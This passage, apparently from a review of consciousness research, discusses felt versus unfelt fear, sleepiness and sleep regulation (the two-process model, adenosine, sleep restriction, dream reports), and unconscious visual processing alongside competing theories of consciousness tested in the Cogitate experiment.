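In this research, awareness means knowing that a picture predicts a shock. A person can know this without feeling afraid, so the research has limited bearing on felt fear. Mertens and Engelhard also left out experiments that tested whether a hidden picture could set off a fear reaction people had earlier learned consciously. Their review weakens the claim that fear learning is automatic, but a consciously learned reaction might still occur without any feeling.

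### Changing the reaction but not the fear

Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, tried to reduce the reaction without making people think about what frightened them. They first scanned the brains of 30 people looking at 3,600 pictures of animals and objects. A computer program learned to recognise the pattern each kind of animal produced in the visual cortex. To recognise the pattern for snakes in one person's brain, for example, it used the patterns from the other 29.

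Seventeen of the participants, who were highly afraid of at least two animals, then trained in the scanner for five days. The researchers asked them to make a disc on a screen grow using any mental strategy they liked, and paid them more for a larger disc. They did not tell them that the disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for one of their feared animals. A second feared animal served as a control.

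After the training, pictures of the target animal produced less sweating and a weaker response in the amygdala, while responses to the control animal did not change significantly. The effects were about as large as those of exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face what they fear. Participants asked to guess which of the two animals had been the target were right 47% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers acknowledged that the training might change only the bodily reaction, and they considered their results consistent with this.

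In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias, and predicted in advance that reported fear would not change. The pandemic interrupted the trial, so they could analyse only 18 of the planned 30 participants. The amygdala's response fell more for the target animal than for the control. Average fear of the target pictures went from 3.6 before training to 3.9 afterwards, a rise that could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a fall of only about a tenth of a point, so the training is unlikely to have reduced reported fear much.

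There are other reasons for caution. The amygdala's response to the control animal also fell somewhat, and by the end it did not differ significantly from the response to the feared animal. The sweating result could not be repeated, because the phobia patients did not sweat measurably more at the feared pictures even before training. The pictures may also not have been frightening enough, and a spider on the patient's arm would be a better test.

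Even if the result holds, it fits LeDoux's view without refuting Panksepp's. The training weakened the response of one part of Panksepp's fear system, so another part, the periaqueductal grey, may have kept producing fear. The result does cast doubt on using an amygdala response or sweaty palms to measure how afraid someone feels.

In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* (2019), Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau compared ratings of fear with skin conductance, a measure of sweating, for 30 kinds of animal. The two correlated at 0.43, so one accounted for about 19% of the variation in the other. Activity in the amygdala and insula better predicted skin conductance, while activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex better predicted reported fear. But participants gave their ratings before the scan, without seeing any pictures,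 so the prefrontal activity might reflect what they believed about their fears rather than what they felt during the scan.

Drugs can also affect the feeling of fear and its bodily signs separately. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* cites LeDoux's observation that drugs that reduce felt fear often leave defensive reactions in place, while those that suppress the reactions do little to reduce the feeling.

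### Does a racing heart cause fear?

In 1884 William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of the body's reaction. On this theory, people are afraid because their hearts pound, rather than the other way round. The theory is hard to test because whatever makes the heart race usually frightens the person as well.

In 2023 Hsueh and colleagues found a way to change only the heart rate. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, they describe how they could use light from outside the body to speed up the heart of a mouse that was moving freely and had met no threat.

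Judging by their behaviour, the mice did not find a raised heart rate of 900 beats a minute unpleasant in itself, but it made them more cautious and anxious in settings that might be risky. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, close to their normal rate, had no such effect, so the change came from the fast rate and not from the pacing itself. The fast rate also activated the back of the insula, which *Cardiac optogenetics* (Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote, 2023) describes as the link between the heart and the anxious behaviour.

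The experiment shows that a signal from the body can change how an animal responds to danger, so a pounding heart is more than a by-product of fear. It also counts against the simplest reading of James, because a racing heart alone did not make the mice anxious. They apparently also needed a reason to be wary.

The experiment also doesn't show that the mice felt their hearts. The signal may have changed their behaviour without any feeling, or they may have felt the beats against the chest wall, as people seem to. The twins' reports of fear after isoproterenol are more direct evidence that bodily signals can cause a feeling. But being in a hospital with a needle in the arm may have influenced how they interpreted a pounding heart.

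### What fear might add to a reflex

Freezing helps an animal that a predator has not yet seen, but it can be fatal once the predator charges. Running is better then, unless there is nowhere to run. A reflex tied to one kind of threat cannot adjust to these differences. A feeling of danger might help because it lasts while the animal tries different responses and grows or fades depending on whether they work. Solms and colleagues make a similar argument about suffocation in their example of the burning building.

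LeDoux suggests that tacit feelings may have let early mammals forage, choose mates and avoid danger more flexibly than reflexes and instincts allowed. Primates could then use explicit models to predict the results of their actions. He calls these ideas highly speculative.

Some animals combine a fixed reaction with a more flexible one. When a predator seizes them, they become completely still, which may cause it to loosen its grip. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* (2025) argues that this stillness begins as a reflex, but that when it ends depends on what the animal knows about escape routes and shelter. The animal may not need to feel anything to use this knowledge, since a brain can represent an exit without any fear. The survival circuits that LeDoux considers unconscious direct attention and promote learning, so they could provide some of this flexibility.

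SM's case cannot settle the question either. Her lack of fear may well have put her in danger, but she had lost both the feeling and much of her ability to detect threats and react to them. A fairer test would change either the feeling or these abilities, but not both. To do something close to this, Cushing and colleagues propose testing whether people with phobias will approach the real animal more readily after neurofeedback. If they approach a spider more closely but report as much fear as before, their avoidance must have depended partly on something other than the fear they report. If they stay just as far away, the feeling may have kept them back, although the training might also have missed the part of the circuit that controls avoidance.

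## Sleepiness and sleep: what is felt and what is not

Sleepiness, like fear, does not always match the bodily process it normally accompanies. A driver can fall asleep while trying hard to stay awake, and someone who has slept too little for two weeks may feel only moderately sleepy but react very slowly. Researchers therefore measure the need for sleep separately from how sleepy people feel, and falling asleep separately from what people experience during sleep.

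| Aspect of sleep | How researchers measure it | What the person notices |
|---|---|---|
| Need for sleep | Slow brain waves in later sleep, mistakes while awake | Nothing directly |
| Sleepiness | Ratings, often from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) | Heaviness, a pull towards bed |
| Falling asleep | Electrodes on the scalp | Usually not the moment itself |
| Experience during sleep | Reports on waking | Dreams, stray thoughts or nothing |

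### A pressure and a clock

Most explanations of sleep timing start from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély developed from experiments on rats. One process is a pressure for sleep that builds up during waking and falls during sleep. The other is a daily clock in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) describes a test in which animals without a working clock still had more slow-wave sleep after being kept awake, so the pressure can build up without the clock.

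*Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment* measures the pressure, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

awake: H = 1 − (1 − H₀) × e^(−t / 18.2)

asleep: H = H₀ × e^(−t / 4.2)

H₀ is the pressure when the person woke up or fell asleep, t is the number of hours since then, and e is about 2.718. The time constants, 18.2 and 4.2 hours, come from a study of eight people. Pressure falls much faster than it builds up, and each extra hour awake adds less than the hour before.

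The table applies the equations to someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. but misses one night.

| Time | Hours awake | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 a.m., after a normal night | 0 | 0.09 |
| 11 p.m., the usual bedtime | 16 | 0.62 |
| 7 a.m., after the missed night | 24 | 0.76 |
| 11 p.m., the next bedtime | 40 | 0.90 |

The pressure at the second bedtime is 44% higher than usual, but an extra hour and a half of sleep removes the difference. According to the model, people make up for lost sleep mostly by sleeping more deeply. Slow-wave activity, the strength of the slow electrical waves typical of deep sleep, fits this prediction well. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reports that slow-wave activity reaches roughly 140% of its normal level after about 40 hours awake.

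*Mathematical models for sleep-wake dynamics* (2013) describes how, in the model, people fall asleep when the pressure reaches an upper threshold and wake when it drops to a lower one, while the clock moves both thresholds up and down over 24 hours. Borbély and his colleagues assumed that lying down, warmth, darkness and a lack of company also lower the upper threshold. This would explain why someone who was alert over lunch nods off in a dim lecture room.

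Sleepiness itself can be estimated by subtracting the clock's signal, C, from the pressure:

sleepiness = H − 0.13 × C

C varies between about −1 and 1. The original model placed its peak in the afternoon. Dijk tested this by having volunteers live on 28-hour days, so they went to bed at every point in the clock's cycle. To his surprise, the clock promoted waking most strongly at about 10 p.m. and least strongly at about 6 a.m.

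With these times, the person who missed a night would have a sleepiness of 0.88 at 6 a.m. and only 0.76 at 10 p.m., after another 16 hours awake. This matches how people commonly feel after a missed night, terrible at dawn and better that evening, even though their need for sleep has grown. The figures are only a guide, because Dijk found that the clock has a larger effect the longer a person has been awake.

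Slow waves are also an imperfect measure of the need for sleep. During long sleeps they fell to a steady level with a time constant of about 2.5 hours, so most of the effect of a long day had worn off well before morning. Yet people kept sleeping, presumably for some benefit. Dijk also reviews experiments in which researchers played sounds that suppressed slow waves without waking the sleeper. People did not sleep longer, but they were considerably sleepier the next day if the sounds had continued all night.

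### Adenosine and caffeine

The pressure in the model is a mathematical quantity, and nobody has found a single place in the brain that tracks it. *Sleep in Normal Aging, Homeostatic and Circadian Regulation* calls adenosine perhaps the best candidate for its chemical basis. Cells produce adenosine when they break down ATP, which supplies their energy. During long periods of waking, adenosine accumulates in the basal forebrain, where it inhibits neurons that keep the cortex active. It declines during sleep.

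*Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* traces the first direct evidence that adenosine promotes sleep to Wilhelm Feldberg and Stephen Sherwood, who made cats sleepy by injecting it into a fluid-filled cavity of the brain. Later researchers found that sleep deprivation increases the number of A1 receptors, one of the two main types through which adenosine promotes sleep. A sleep-deprived brain, which contains more adenosine, may therefore also become more sensitive to it.

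Caffeine blocks both A1 receptors and the other main type, A2A receptors. *Caffeine and Primary (Migraine) Headaches* reports that a single cup of coffee blocks both appreciably. The adenosine is still there, so coffee can make people feel less sleepy without providing what sleep would have. *The Impact of Genetic Variations in ADORA2A* notes that caffeine also weakens the electrical signs of sleep pressure, both in waking and in later sleep.

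The two receptors may have different functions. *Gating and the Need for Sleep* (Lazarus, Oishi and colleagues, 2019) links A1 receptors to the need for sleep and A2A receptors to whether sleep can begin. If this is right, a person could need sleep badly and still be unable to fall asleep. Experiments on mice complicate this division, because mice bred without A1 receptors responded to sleep loss much as normal mice did, while those without A2A receptors responded less. However, a brain that develops without a receptor may compensate for its absence, as young mice do when they lose their hunger neurons.

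### When sleepiness stops rising

If sleepiness closely tracked the need for sleep, people who slept too little every night should feel steadily worse. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes a test of this prediction that Van Dongen, Dinges and their colleagues first published in 2003. They randomly assigned 34 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks in a laboratory. Every two hours while awake, the volunteers spent ten minutes responding as fast as they could to a signal. The researchers counted lapses, meaning responses that took half a second or longer.

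Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group but increased throughout the two weeks in the six-hour and four-hour groups. By the end, the four-hour group had almost as many lapses as another group had during the daytime after up to three nights without sleep. The six-hour and four-hour groups rated themselves sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings then rose only slightly and did not differ significantly between the groups. The volunteers seemed largely unaware of how much worse they were performing.

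The two-process model predicts that with four hours of sleep a night, sleep pressure at bedtime reaches about 0.77 within three days and then levels off. Slow waves in the volunteers' sleep also changed little after the first few nights. Sleepiness may therefore have followed sleep pressure reasonably well but not reflected a slower harmful effect of sleep loss that the model leaves out. Either way, sleepiness was a poor guide to whether the volunteers had slept enough.

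Later studies partly agree. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, average sleepiness on the nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.7 over four days of short sleep and was still 4.7 after seven. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* reports that lapses increased more than twice as fast in a second week of five-hour nights as in the first. The increase did not speed up like this with six and a half hours a night.

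However, ratings do not always level off. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, people on restricted sleep rated their alertness at 81 in the first week and 53 in the third, while their average reaction time rose from about 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. The experiment also tested people at unfavourable times on their body clocks, which may have made the decline easier to feel. People on an ordinary schedule might get used to being tired and compare each day with the one before.

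### What people report when woken

Sleep has two main forms, REM and non-REM. In REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements, the brain's electrical activity looks somewhat like it does during waking, and most muscles are limp. Non-REM sleep runs from the light stage N1, at sleep onset, through N2 to the deep stage N3, which has the most slow brain waves.

In early studies, more than 70% of people woken from REM sleep reported a dream, while people woken from other stages rarely did. Many researchers concluded that dreaming was specific to REM sleep. *What about dreams?* explains that non-REM reports turned out to be common once researchers changed the criteria for collecting them. A sleeper may have had a single image or a simple thought, which not everyone would call a dream. In *A dream EEG and mentation database*, Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) give current reporting rates of about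 85% for awakenings from REM sleep and 40–60% for those from non-REM sleep.

Wong and colleagues combined 20 datasets covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. Within non-REM sleep, people reported experiences less often the deeper they had been sleeping. They reported experiences more often after REM sleep than after N2, and even more often after N1, when people often see strange images as they drift off. Brain damage can also affect dreaming without affecting REM sleep, and vice versa. Some patients with forebrain damage stop recalling dreams although their REM sleep is intact, while others still recall dreams after damage to regions that generate REM sleep.

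People who report no experience on waking may have had none or may have forgotten it. Some wake certain that they were dreaming but recall nothing about the dream, which researchers call a white dream. Others may have forgotten even that they dreamed. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, partly avoid this problem because they can signal with agreed eye movements while still asleep. But lucid dreams are rare and may not be typical of other dreams.

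Several studies have found that slow waves are weaker just before people wake from a dream than before they wake with nothing to report. In some recordings the difference is clearest at the back of the cortex, which bears on the dispute over whether consciousness depends more on posterior or frontal regions. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* objects that attempts to repeat the best-known result have been inconsistent, and that one blinded analysis found no significant difference. Using a larger collection of recordings, Wong and colleagues could predict whether people would report an experience, in both REM and non-REM sleep. The features they used might still reflect how well a sleeper will remember a dream, rather than the dreaming itself.

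### Feeling awake while asleep

People can also be wrong about whether they were asleep. Some patients with insomnia insist that they barely slept on nights when electrodes recorded normal or nearly normal sleep. *Sleep State Misperception in Insomnia* notes that standard measures, such as total sleep time and the proportion of time spent in each sleep stage, explain little of the mismatch. *Temporal changes in the discrepancy between subjective and objective sleep* points out that others think they slept well when their sleep was short or broken.

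Good sleepers often believe they were awake when they were asleep. In *Multimodal assessment of sleep-wake perception in insomnia disorder*, researchers woke people from non-REM sleep 559 times and asked whether they had been asleep or awake. Healthy participants said "awake" about 49% of the time on average, and patients with insomnia about 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet in the morning the patients reported much less sleep than the healthy participants. One possible reason is that healthy sleepers forget most of the night. *Chronic insomnia, REM sleep instability and emotional dysregulation* describes how they rarely remember anything between going to bed and getting up, even when recordings show that they woke during the night.

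Waking people repeatedly may make their sleep feel lighter, so 49% is probably too high for an undisturbed night. The electrodes may also miss small areas of the brain that remain active. Feeling deeply asleep also seems to depend on more than the strength of the slow waves. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* found that immersive dreams went with a feeling of deep sleep even late in the night, when sleep pressure was low. The study was correlational, so the dreams may not have caused the feeling.

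### Why feel sleepy if sleep comes anyway?

Sleep, like emptying the bladder, will eventually happen without a decision, possibly at a bad moment. An animal that falls asleep wherever it is may be cold or exposed to predators. It also cannot eat, mate or look after its young while asleep. Feeling sleepy hours before sleep becomes unavoidable gives an animal time to find shelter or finish a meal.

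People seem to use sleepiness in this way. Shochat, Santhi and colleagues (2021), in *Sleepiness is a signal to go to bed*, asked 19 students to rate their sleepiness every half-hour in the evening, over a total of 771 days. When a student's rating was one point higher than usual on the nine-point scale, the student went to bed 20 minutes earlier and slept 11 minutes longer on average. The link was weaker in students who usually went to bed late. Van Dongen and Dinges also observe that people can choose to ignore the signal for a while.

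Sleepiness also changes what people want. In *Peripheral Inflammation and Sleep Loss Induce Coordinated Motivational Changes*, sleepier people were keener to get ready for bed and less keen on exercise or company. They would give up more money to be allowed to go to bed, but would not walk further for it. Their hunger and thirst were unchanged, so sleepiness does not dull every other need.

Mice prepare for sleep by building nests, and *Sleep loss suppresses the motivation to prepare for sleep* found that keeping them awake for six hours made them less inclined to do so. If the same happens in people, feeling sleepy is most useful early, while a person still has the energy to get ready for bed. An exhausted person may fall asleep on the sofa without getting ready at all.

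As with fear, to show that the feeling of sleepiness itself matters, researchers would have to change it without changing the brain processes behind it. Caffeine cannot do this because it makes people feel more alert and also acts on the receptors that help to start sleep, so a later bedtime after coffee could come from either effect.

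## What the brain does without awareness, and theories of what becomes conscious

Researchers can show someone a picture twice under almost the same conditions and have the person notice it only once. This lets them separate a process from the experience of it more cleanly in vision than in hunger, fear or sleepiness, so the best-known theories of what becomes conscious rest mainly on experiments with pictures.

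### Responding to what one does not see

Researchers can hide a word by flashing it briefly and then covering it with a pattern, a technique called masking that was also used in some of the fear-learning experiments. People report seeing only the pattern, but the word still has some effects. According to a review of unconscious processing in humans by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, people shown a hidden "cat" recognise "dog" sooner than "car". In another experiment, the hidden name of an iced tea brand made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

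Masked words do slightly speed up responses to related words, but several claims that subtle cues change more complex behaviour have failed to replicate. One is a well-known report that people walk more slowly after reading words about old age.

People can also become aware of a masked word after it has disappeared. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word* (2026), people identified a masked written word more often if they then heard a related word, and they said they had seen it more clearly. The spoken word did not help them report where the written word had appeared or whether it was in capitals. Their brains had evidently kept the written word's meaning briefly after losing the details of its appearance.

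Brain damage can leave people able to respond to things they are not aware of seeing. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* traces this discovery to work in the 1950s, 60s and 70s with several groups of patients, including people with blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, and say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when researchers ask them to guess, they can often point to a light there or tell which way it is moving. One man, known as TN, had lost this cortex on both sides to strokes. He walked down a cluttered corridor without touching any obstacles, although he did not know they were there.

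Visual pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex probably guided him. However, some patients with blindsight have a vague sense that something has happened. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that they have very poor conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing.

### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, which lies beneath the back of the cerebral cortex, contains more neurons than the cortex. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi pointed out that it also receives orderly input from the outside world and controls several outputs, yet damaging or removing it has very little direct effect on experience. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and slurred her speech but was plainly conscious.

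The cerebellum times and corrects movements. Someone reaching for a cup is aware of the cup and vaguely aware of their arm, but not of the many small adjustments that keep the hand on course. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* reports that activity in the cerebellum varies with a person's level of consciousness. This doesn't show that the cerebellum contributes to experience, since it constantly exchanges signals with the cortex and its activity may change only because the cortex's does.

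### How practice makes a task automatic

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained volunteers until an effortful task became automatic. The volunteers memorised a few consonants and watched for any of them in a rapid series of displays. The letters to find always came from one part of the alphabet, such as B to L, and the letters to ignore came from another, such as Q to Z. Over 2,100 trials the volunteers improved greatly, and the target letters began to stand out without a deliberate search. The researchers then swapped the two sets. Performance fell below its starting level, and the volunteers needed nearly 1,000 trials to get back to it.

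In related experiments, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. The search stayed effortful however long people practised, and it took longer with each extra letter they had to remember. Practice therefore seems to work by linking a stimulus to a fixed response. A beginner has to keep the list in mind and compare every letter with it. Once the link has formed, the letter draws attention without this comparison. But people cannot break the link just by deciding to, which is why swapping the sets was so disruptive.

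Control of a practised skill also tends to shift from the cortex to regions beneath it, according to Rethink Priorities. Part of the activity can still be conscious, since Shiffrin and Schneider's volunteers still saw the letters.

### Learning across a gap

Some researchers have looked for tasks that the brain cannot do without awareness. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which an animal or person learns that one event predicts another that follows after a short gap.

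In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played sounds to volunteers who were watching a silent film. One sound predicted a puff of air to the eye, and the researchers measured whether people learned to blink in advance. In the simpler version, delay conditioning, the sound continued until the puff arrived. People learned to blink in advance whether or not they could later say which sound had predicted the puff. In the trace version, the sound stopped half a second or a second before the puff, and only the people who had noticed the connection learned to blink. Patients with damage to the hippocampus learned the delay version but not the trace version.

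The cerebellum can link a sound and a puff of air that overlap. If there is a gap between them, the brain has to keep a record of the sound until the puff arrives, and this seems to require the hippocampus and cortex. Clark and Squire suggested that it also requires awareness.

Later studies have produced conflicting results for both versions. In 2011 Peter Lovibond and colleagues found that people needed to be aware of the connection even for delay conditioning. Other results suggest that trace conditioning can occur with little or no awareness. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative learned to blink after a gap, although anaesthetised volunteers did not. Those patients may have been more aware than they seemed, since the ones who learned also tended to recover better. Hidden awareness is a less plausible explanation for guinea pigs that learned across a short gap with their forebrains surgically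 disconnected. Trace conditioning is therefore an uncertain sign of consciousness, especially when the gap is short.

### Hidden sums and the problem of proof

In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people can do arithmetic without consciously seeing the problem. They showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye and a subtraction, such as 9 − 3 − 4, to the other. The patterns can keep the subtraction out of awareness for a second or more. People then read a number aloud, and they were slightly faster if it was the answer, here 2. The effect did not appear for additions in the same task.

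Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2018 and found an effect for additions but not for subtractions. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original data and concluded that the evidence was weaker than Sklar and colleagues had claimed, and that it did not even show a difference between subtraction and addition. Unconscious arithmetic may exist, but these experiments don't establish it.

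Proving that nobody saw the sums is also hard. Researchers usually test separately what participants can see and exclude those who score too well. Suppose the test has 40 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who is guessing gets about 20 right and would score 26 or more only about 4% of the time, so researchers might treat a score of 26 or more as evidence of seeing. But someone who sees enough to be right 60% of the time would still score below 26 on about two tests in three, and be counted as unaware.

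The psychologist David Shanks has pointed out that excluding the high scorers does not solve this problem. Some of the people who remain saw something but scored low on the test by chance, and they may see just as much during the arithmetic.

Such research is stronger when it makes the same brief picture visible in some trials and invisible in others. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) did this with pairs of objects that either belonged together or did not. Each pair appeared for 30 milliseconds. When a mask followed almost at once, the researchers found no sign that people had registered the relation. When they delayed the mask to 200 milliseconds, people judged the relation correctly 85% of the time, and their brain activity also reflected it. The pictures lasted equally long in both cases, so their brevity cannot explain the difference.

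The brain may not need awareness to process simpler features. In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access* (2026), a cue to one eye briefly sped up responses to whatever that eye saw next, although people could not tell which eye had received the cue. But the researchers tested this ability only at the beginning of the experiment, and some participants might have learned to identify the eye later.

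### Four theories

In 2022, supporters of several theories of consciousness debated publicly, and they later published their positions in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025). They disagreed about how the brain makes something conscious, and even about how to tell whether it has done so.

Stanislas Dehaene presented global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness as the sharing of information across the brain. Specialised areas first analyse a picture in parallel, without awareness. If the signal is strong and attention amplifies it, activity suddenly spreads through a network of long-range neurons in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. This spread, called ignition, keeps the information active for at least 100–200 milliseconds and makes it available for speech, memory and planning. The network can hold only one piece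 of information at a time.

Workspace theorists therefore distinguish two ways a stimulus can go unnoticed. Lubashevskiy and Lubashevsky (2026), in *A Non-Hermitian Potential Well Formalism for Conscious–Preconscious–Subliminal Processing*, explain that a subliminal stimulus is too weak to cause ignition however much attention it gets, while a preconscious stimulus is strong enough but attention is elsewhere. The filmgoer's full bladder would be preconscious until the film ended.

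Dehaene cites an experiment in which monkeys reported whether they had seen a faint dot. Their visual cortex responded strongly to the dot whether or not they reported it. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex showed ignition only when the monkeys reported a dot, including when there was none. This fits the theory, but the prefrontal activity might reflect the decision to report a dot rather than the experience of seeing one.

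In Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience starts earlier. For about the first 100 milliseconds, signals sweep forward through the visual areas, which detect colours, shapes and even faces. The sweep may continue to frontal areas that prepare actions, but Lamme considers all of it unconscious, because it also occurs with masked pictures. Higher visual areas then send signals back to lower ones, and this exchange combines the features into a single scene. Lamme argues that the person now sees the picture, whether or not the information spreads far enough to be reported. If the same applies to signals from the bladder, the filmgoer may have felt them throughout the film.

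Lamme's evidence includes an illusion in which people see a shape suggested only by its corners. Distracting people left the brain's response to the shape intact, but masking, which disrupts the feedback in visual cortex, removed it. The brain can therefore assemble the shape without full attention. Distracted people often could not report the shape, so it is harder to say whether they experienced it.

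Tononi's integrated information theory, which Melanie Boly presented, begins with the properties of experience. An experience is unified, so the theory requires its physical basis to be unified too, with parts that strongly affect one another. In the 2004 version, Tononi measured this by dividing a system into two parts, A and B:

Φ = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A)

EI(A → B) is the information that B would carry about A if A were put into all its possible states at random. Φ (phi) is calculated across the division where the parts affect each other least, so it is low if the system separates easily. In Tononi's example, 24 elements in three tightly connected groups of eight form three small systems with a Φ of 20 bits each, instead of one large system. Adding more such groups would not raise the Φ of any of them. He thinks the cerebellum resembles this network, because distant patches of it hardly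 interact. Later versions of the theory calculate Φ differently.

The theory also explains why people lose consciousness in deep sleep, although their neurons remain active. A magnetic pulse applied to a waking person's cortex triggers a complex pattern of activity. In deep non-REM sleep, the response is short, simple and confined to a small area.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) describes an important objection to this theory. In principle, engineers could replace a network that has feedback with a larger one that has none but behaves identically, including in its reports about experience. The theory would give the two networks different values of Φ, and no behavioural experiment could show whether it was right. Supporters reply that behaviour should not be the only evidence.

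Stephen Fleming presented higher-order theories, which hold that a brain state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state, as in LeDoux's account of fear. The first representation of an apple, for example, can guide a person's hand without being conscious. In Fleming's own version, the second representation contains little detail and mainly tracks whether the first is reliable or just noise.

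He points to experiments in which changing activity in the prefrontal cortex made people more or less confident in what they had seen, without changing how accurate they were. This shows that the brain can monitor its perceptions separately from using them. The link to experience is indirect, because someone can see an apple clearly without judging how confident they are.

### What the theories imply about the gut and the cerebellum

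These theorists rarely discuss the gut, so the table partly extends their general principles to it.

| Theory | Why people would not feel gut reflexes | Why people would not feel cerebellar processing |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The neurons involved do not connect to the workspace, or their signals are too weak for ignition | The calculations stay in specialised circuits, and only some results reach the workspace |
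| Recurrent processing | The signals do not produce the right exchange between sensory areas | Signals travel mostly forward |
| Integrated information | The local circuits lie outside the main integrated system | The modules work almost independently |
| Higher-order | The brain does not represent itself as being in these states | The cerebellum guides movement without a second representation |

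Recurrent processing theory needs to specify which kinds of feedback produce experience. The cerebellum fits the theory fairly well: *The evolution of human-type consciousness* (Ben Zvi, 2025) describes its processing as largely one-way, with little feedback. But the gut wall contains circuits with feedback, and a feedback loop corrects blood pressure. So far the theory covers only sensory processing in the cortex, and it does not explain why feedback should produce experience there but not elsewhere.

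The cerebellum is also less isolated than integrated information theory seems to require. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that its many connections with the cortex make it hard to see why it should lie outside the conscious system. In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch had argued that circuits looping out of the cortex and back can influence an experience without being part of its physical basis. Even if they are right, the theory leaves open whether small, separate circuits might have slight experiences of their own.

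The cortex responded weakly to the rectal balloon when it was not felt, which fits workspace theory quite well. But the felt balloon was also larger, so the difference in response might only reflect the stronger stimulus.

None of the four theories explains by itself why people feel hunger but not blood pressure. Signals about both reach the brainstem, and pathways continue from there to the cortex. A workspace theorist could say that only hunger causes ignition, and a higher-order theorist could say that the brain monitors only hunger. Either might be true, but both theorists would still need to explain why the brain treats the two signals differently.

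### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory to test the two against each other. The supporters agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

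The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, and watched for a few targets. Each picture was clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and measured the magnetic fields of another 102 people's brains. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
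|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Type of picture in both places, but its orientation reliably only at the back |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | Activity continues at the back | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Continued activity at some sites at the back, and a prefrontal response only at the start |
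| Which areas synchronise? | Higher and lower visual areas, throughout | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and mixed evidence for a brief link with the front |

Using recordings from the electrodes, a computer program could distinguish faces from objects more than 95% of the time from activity at the back of the cortex, and about 70% of the time from prefrontal activity. Guessing would give 50%. The program could also tell which way a face was turned from activity at the back, but not from prefrontal activity. This is a problem for workspace theory, because people could see which way the faces were turned.

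The missing response when a picture disappeared is a bigger problem. People clearly notice when a blank screen replaces a face, so the workspace should update. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses, one when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected its disappearance.

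The most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony. This result is less conclusive because only 12 electrodes were in the lowest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, but this was enough to meet the agreed standard.

Supporters of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They pointed out that the predicted ignition did occur when a picture appeared, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. They also objected that every picture was visible, so the experiment could not test their central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. This is a fair limitation, but it doesn't explain the missing second response. Gibbons, McBride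 and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan a follow-up with monkeys and mice. For this follow-up, workspace theory no longer makes a strong prediction about what happens when a picture disappears.

Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the results confirmed their view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. They suggested that synchrony might occur at other frequencies, or that denser electrodes would detect it. But the results don't show that the back of the cortex is enough, because all the participants also had a working prefrontal cortex. Recurrent processing theory would also predict much of the activity at the back, and nobody measured Φ itself.

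### Recordings from the thalamus

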